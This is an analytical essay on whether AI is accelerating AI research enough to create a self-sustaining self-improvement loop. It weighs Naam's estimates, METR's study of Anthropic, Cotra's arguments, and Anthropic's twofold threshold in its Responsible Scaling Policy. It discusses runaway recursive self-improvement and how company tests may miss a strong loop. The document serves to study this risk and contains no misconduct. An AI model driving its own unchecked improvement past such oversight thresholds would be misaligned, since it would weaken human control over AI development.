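Dwarkesh Patel guesses that an automated researcher would do 50 times as much work as a human, which suggests how much further the response could rise. If staff and computing power count equally, 50 times the labour raises research effort about sevenfold. At *r* = 1, that increase would be enough if it happened while ECI rose by no more than about 13 points, roughly a year of progress at recent rates. But Patel bases his optimism on mathematics, and the gain would be smaller if computing power matters more than staff in AI research.

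### Naam's estimate

In his September 2026 essay, Naam estimates a much larger gap. He concludes from the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If he means the same product of elasticities, that product is only 0.1 to 0.2. With *r* at 1 and *a* at 6.5, each ECI point would then add 1.5–3% to research effort, and 16 points would multiply it by 1.3 to 1.6.

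By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, the loop is already more than half as strong as it needs to be. But they base this on a fourfold gain for staff, which they call very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, with computing power counting as much as staff, gives a strength of 0.14, in the middle of Naam's range. So the two estimates may differ mostly because they rely to different degrees on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves.

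Naam also distrusts benchmarks. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, time horizons double with every five ECI points, so GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about four hours. That is 16 times the 15 minutes Naam found inside OpenAI. But a low starting point doesn't make the loop weak, because *e* depends on how much each further ECI point adds.

The two also differ about what could push the loop past the threshold. Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. The first is AI that makes human researchers more productive, the next three involve increasing autonomy with diminishing returns, and the fifth is a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first two and expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. The condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*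 can be met without such a breakthrough, because the loop crosses the threshold even if *e* rises gradually from 9% to 16%.

Naam disagrees with Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, about λ, or how much extra researchers help. For a given *r*, a higher λ makes the loop respond faster but doesn't move the threshold, so this dispute matters less here than one might expect. Naam's doubts about parallel agents are a reason to expect a lower *r* only if agents get in one another's way more than past researchers did.

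Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake. Within about two months, there was evidence that he might have underestimated it too.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews with employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of an AI company's self-improvement loop so far.

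METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

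METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own.

The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the subject. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and according to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely growth in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

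There are several reasons for caution about the measured speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. AECI consists of tasks with easily checked results, where AI tends to progress fastest. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, METR says that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that AECI has sometimes understated how fast models were becoming more useful in practice.

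Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. METR's independence gives that judgement some weight, though METR also admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

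In its report, METR found no significant evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which counts against the objections about bottlenecks. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. The study also wouldn't detect a bottleneck that appears in the third year of an acceleration.

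### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that better algorithms are only part of progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. She allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers' labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If experiment compute matters equally and doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner,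 so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that the required speed-up is now about tenfold, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff at Anthropic report, but the agreement isn't very strong evidence. The staff figure is unreliable, and Cotra's depends heavily on the size of the overall speed-up. On the same assumptions, before allowing for the loss of easy improvements, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would require labour to be only 3.2 times as fast, and a speed-up of 2.9 would require 23 times.

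Even a tenfold speed-up might leave the loop too weak to sustain itself. If computing power counts as much as labor, the speed-up would raise research effort about 3.2-fold. At *r* = 1, that increase would sustain the loop only if it came from a capability gain of about 7.5 ECI points or less. Opus 4.8 was 16 points ahead of the model released with Anthropic's first coding agent, so the average response over that period would be too weak, although the response to the newest models could be strong enough.

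### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress. Suppose growth in chips, staff and other outside inputs would raise capability by 10 points a year, and the strength of the loop is 0.5. The 10 points lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5 more, and the total approaches 20. In general, once growth has settled, a loop of strength *s* multiplies it by

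$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

A loop half as strong as it needs to be should therefore double the pace. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates, attributing the whole speed-up to AI.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| METR, lowest analysis | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | 0.5 |
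| Cunningham and colleagues, with a fourfold gain | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| METR, highest analysis | 2.9 | 0.7 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration in METR's main analysis, the loop's strength is about 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's estimate and close to the calibration's value for a somewhat exaggerated fourfold gain. All these values are below 1.

The formula assumes that growth has settled, which may take more than a year. Anthropic has to train a new model before the model can help with research, and extra research takes time to add up. A loop with a strength above 1 would also begin with a modest speed-up, so at first it would look much like a weaker loop that had already reached its final pace. If the strength stays at 0.5, Anthropic will keep making about two years of progress a year, but if it rises towards 1, the pace will keep increasing even without faster growth in chips or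 staff.

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. That may turn out to be right, but it follows from a doubled pace only if the loop is already much stronger than the table suggests or gets stronger quickly. She thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that the loop will get stronger quickly, because better models should automate more of the research. The weak-link objection is that each further step may be harder to automate than the last. A second year of data would be far more informative about this than a better analysis of the first year.

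### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to precautions as its models become more dangerous, includes a formal test for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

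In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

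Anthropic's estimates have risen towards two. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October. With so few models, one or two strong ones can change the estimate a lot.

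The main difficulty is the difference in baselines, not whether 1.9 counts as two. The policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compares it with Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that, a speed-up of 1.9 on METR's measure is only about 1.6 on the policy's. The second part of the test is easier to pass because AI only has to be a plausible cause, and METR's guess of 80% would satisfy it.

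A company could pass the test even if the loop can't sustain itself. Suppose a new tool doubles research effort once and then never improves. At *r* = 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes twice as high as it would have been, which equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate of tripling each year. Progress is faster for a while and then returns to its old pace. A larger one-off gain could keep a company above the threshold for longer.

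The test can also miss a strong loop. If a company's supply of chips grows more slowly than before, AI has to contribute much more to keep overall progress at the same pace, and the speed-up may never reach a factor of two.

### Steady growth and a stronger loop

Public models show much less acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

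Several things could explain the difference. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, which would raise its own rate of progress without raising the best score in the industry. Anthropic's strongest models are not public, so Epoch AI's figures can't include them. AECI is also a different index from Epoch AI's.

However, a steady trend doesn't show that the loop is weak or unchanging, because training compute also affects the score. The next table uses *a* = 6.5 to show how many ECI points a year different combinations would bring.

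| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 17 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 12 |
| 2 times | 6.75 times | 17 |
| 9 times | 3 times | 21 |

The first row uses historical growth rates, and its result is close to Epoch AI's trend. If growth in training compute then slowed to one doubling a year, the index would normally rise by only 12 points a year. If AI sped up algorithmic progress enough to offset this, as in the third row, the index would keep rising by 17 points a year. The index alone would therefore not show that the loop had become much stronger, with efficiency doubling about 1.7 times as often.

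The last row shows the opposite mistake. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd warned in spring 2026 that the jump in capability with Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. One year of compute growth at that rate would add over 4 points to the index even if the loop contributed nothing.

METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures and ruled this out as the cause of the acceleration there. But inputs other than training compute could also raise the pace, including faster hiring, more experiments and more spending on data. These are harder to separate from AI's contribution, because a company that finds AI useful may also increase its other inputs.

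To separate them, outsiders would need to know how fast each input is growing and how much a company spends on it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for these figures, as well as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that come from AI. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. If the analysis gives an overall speed-up without the inputs, the strength of the loop will be nearly as uncertain as before.
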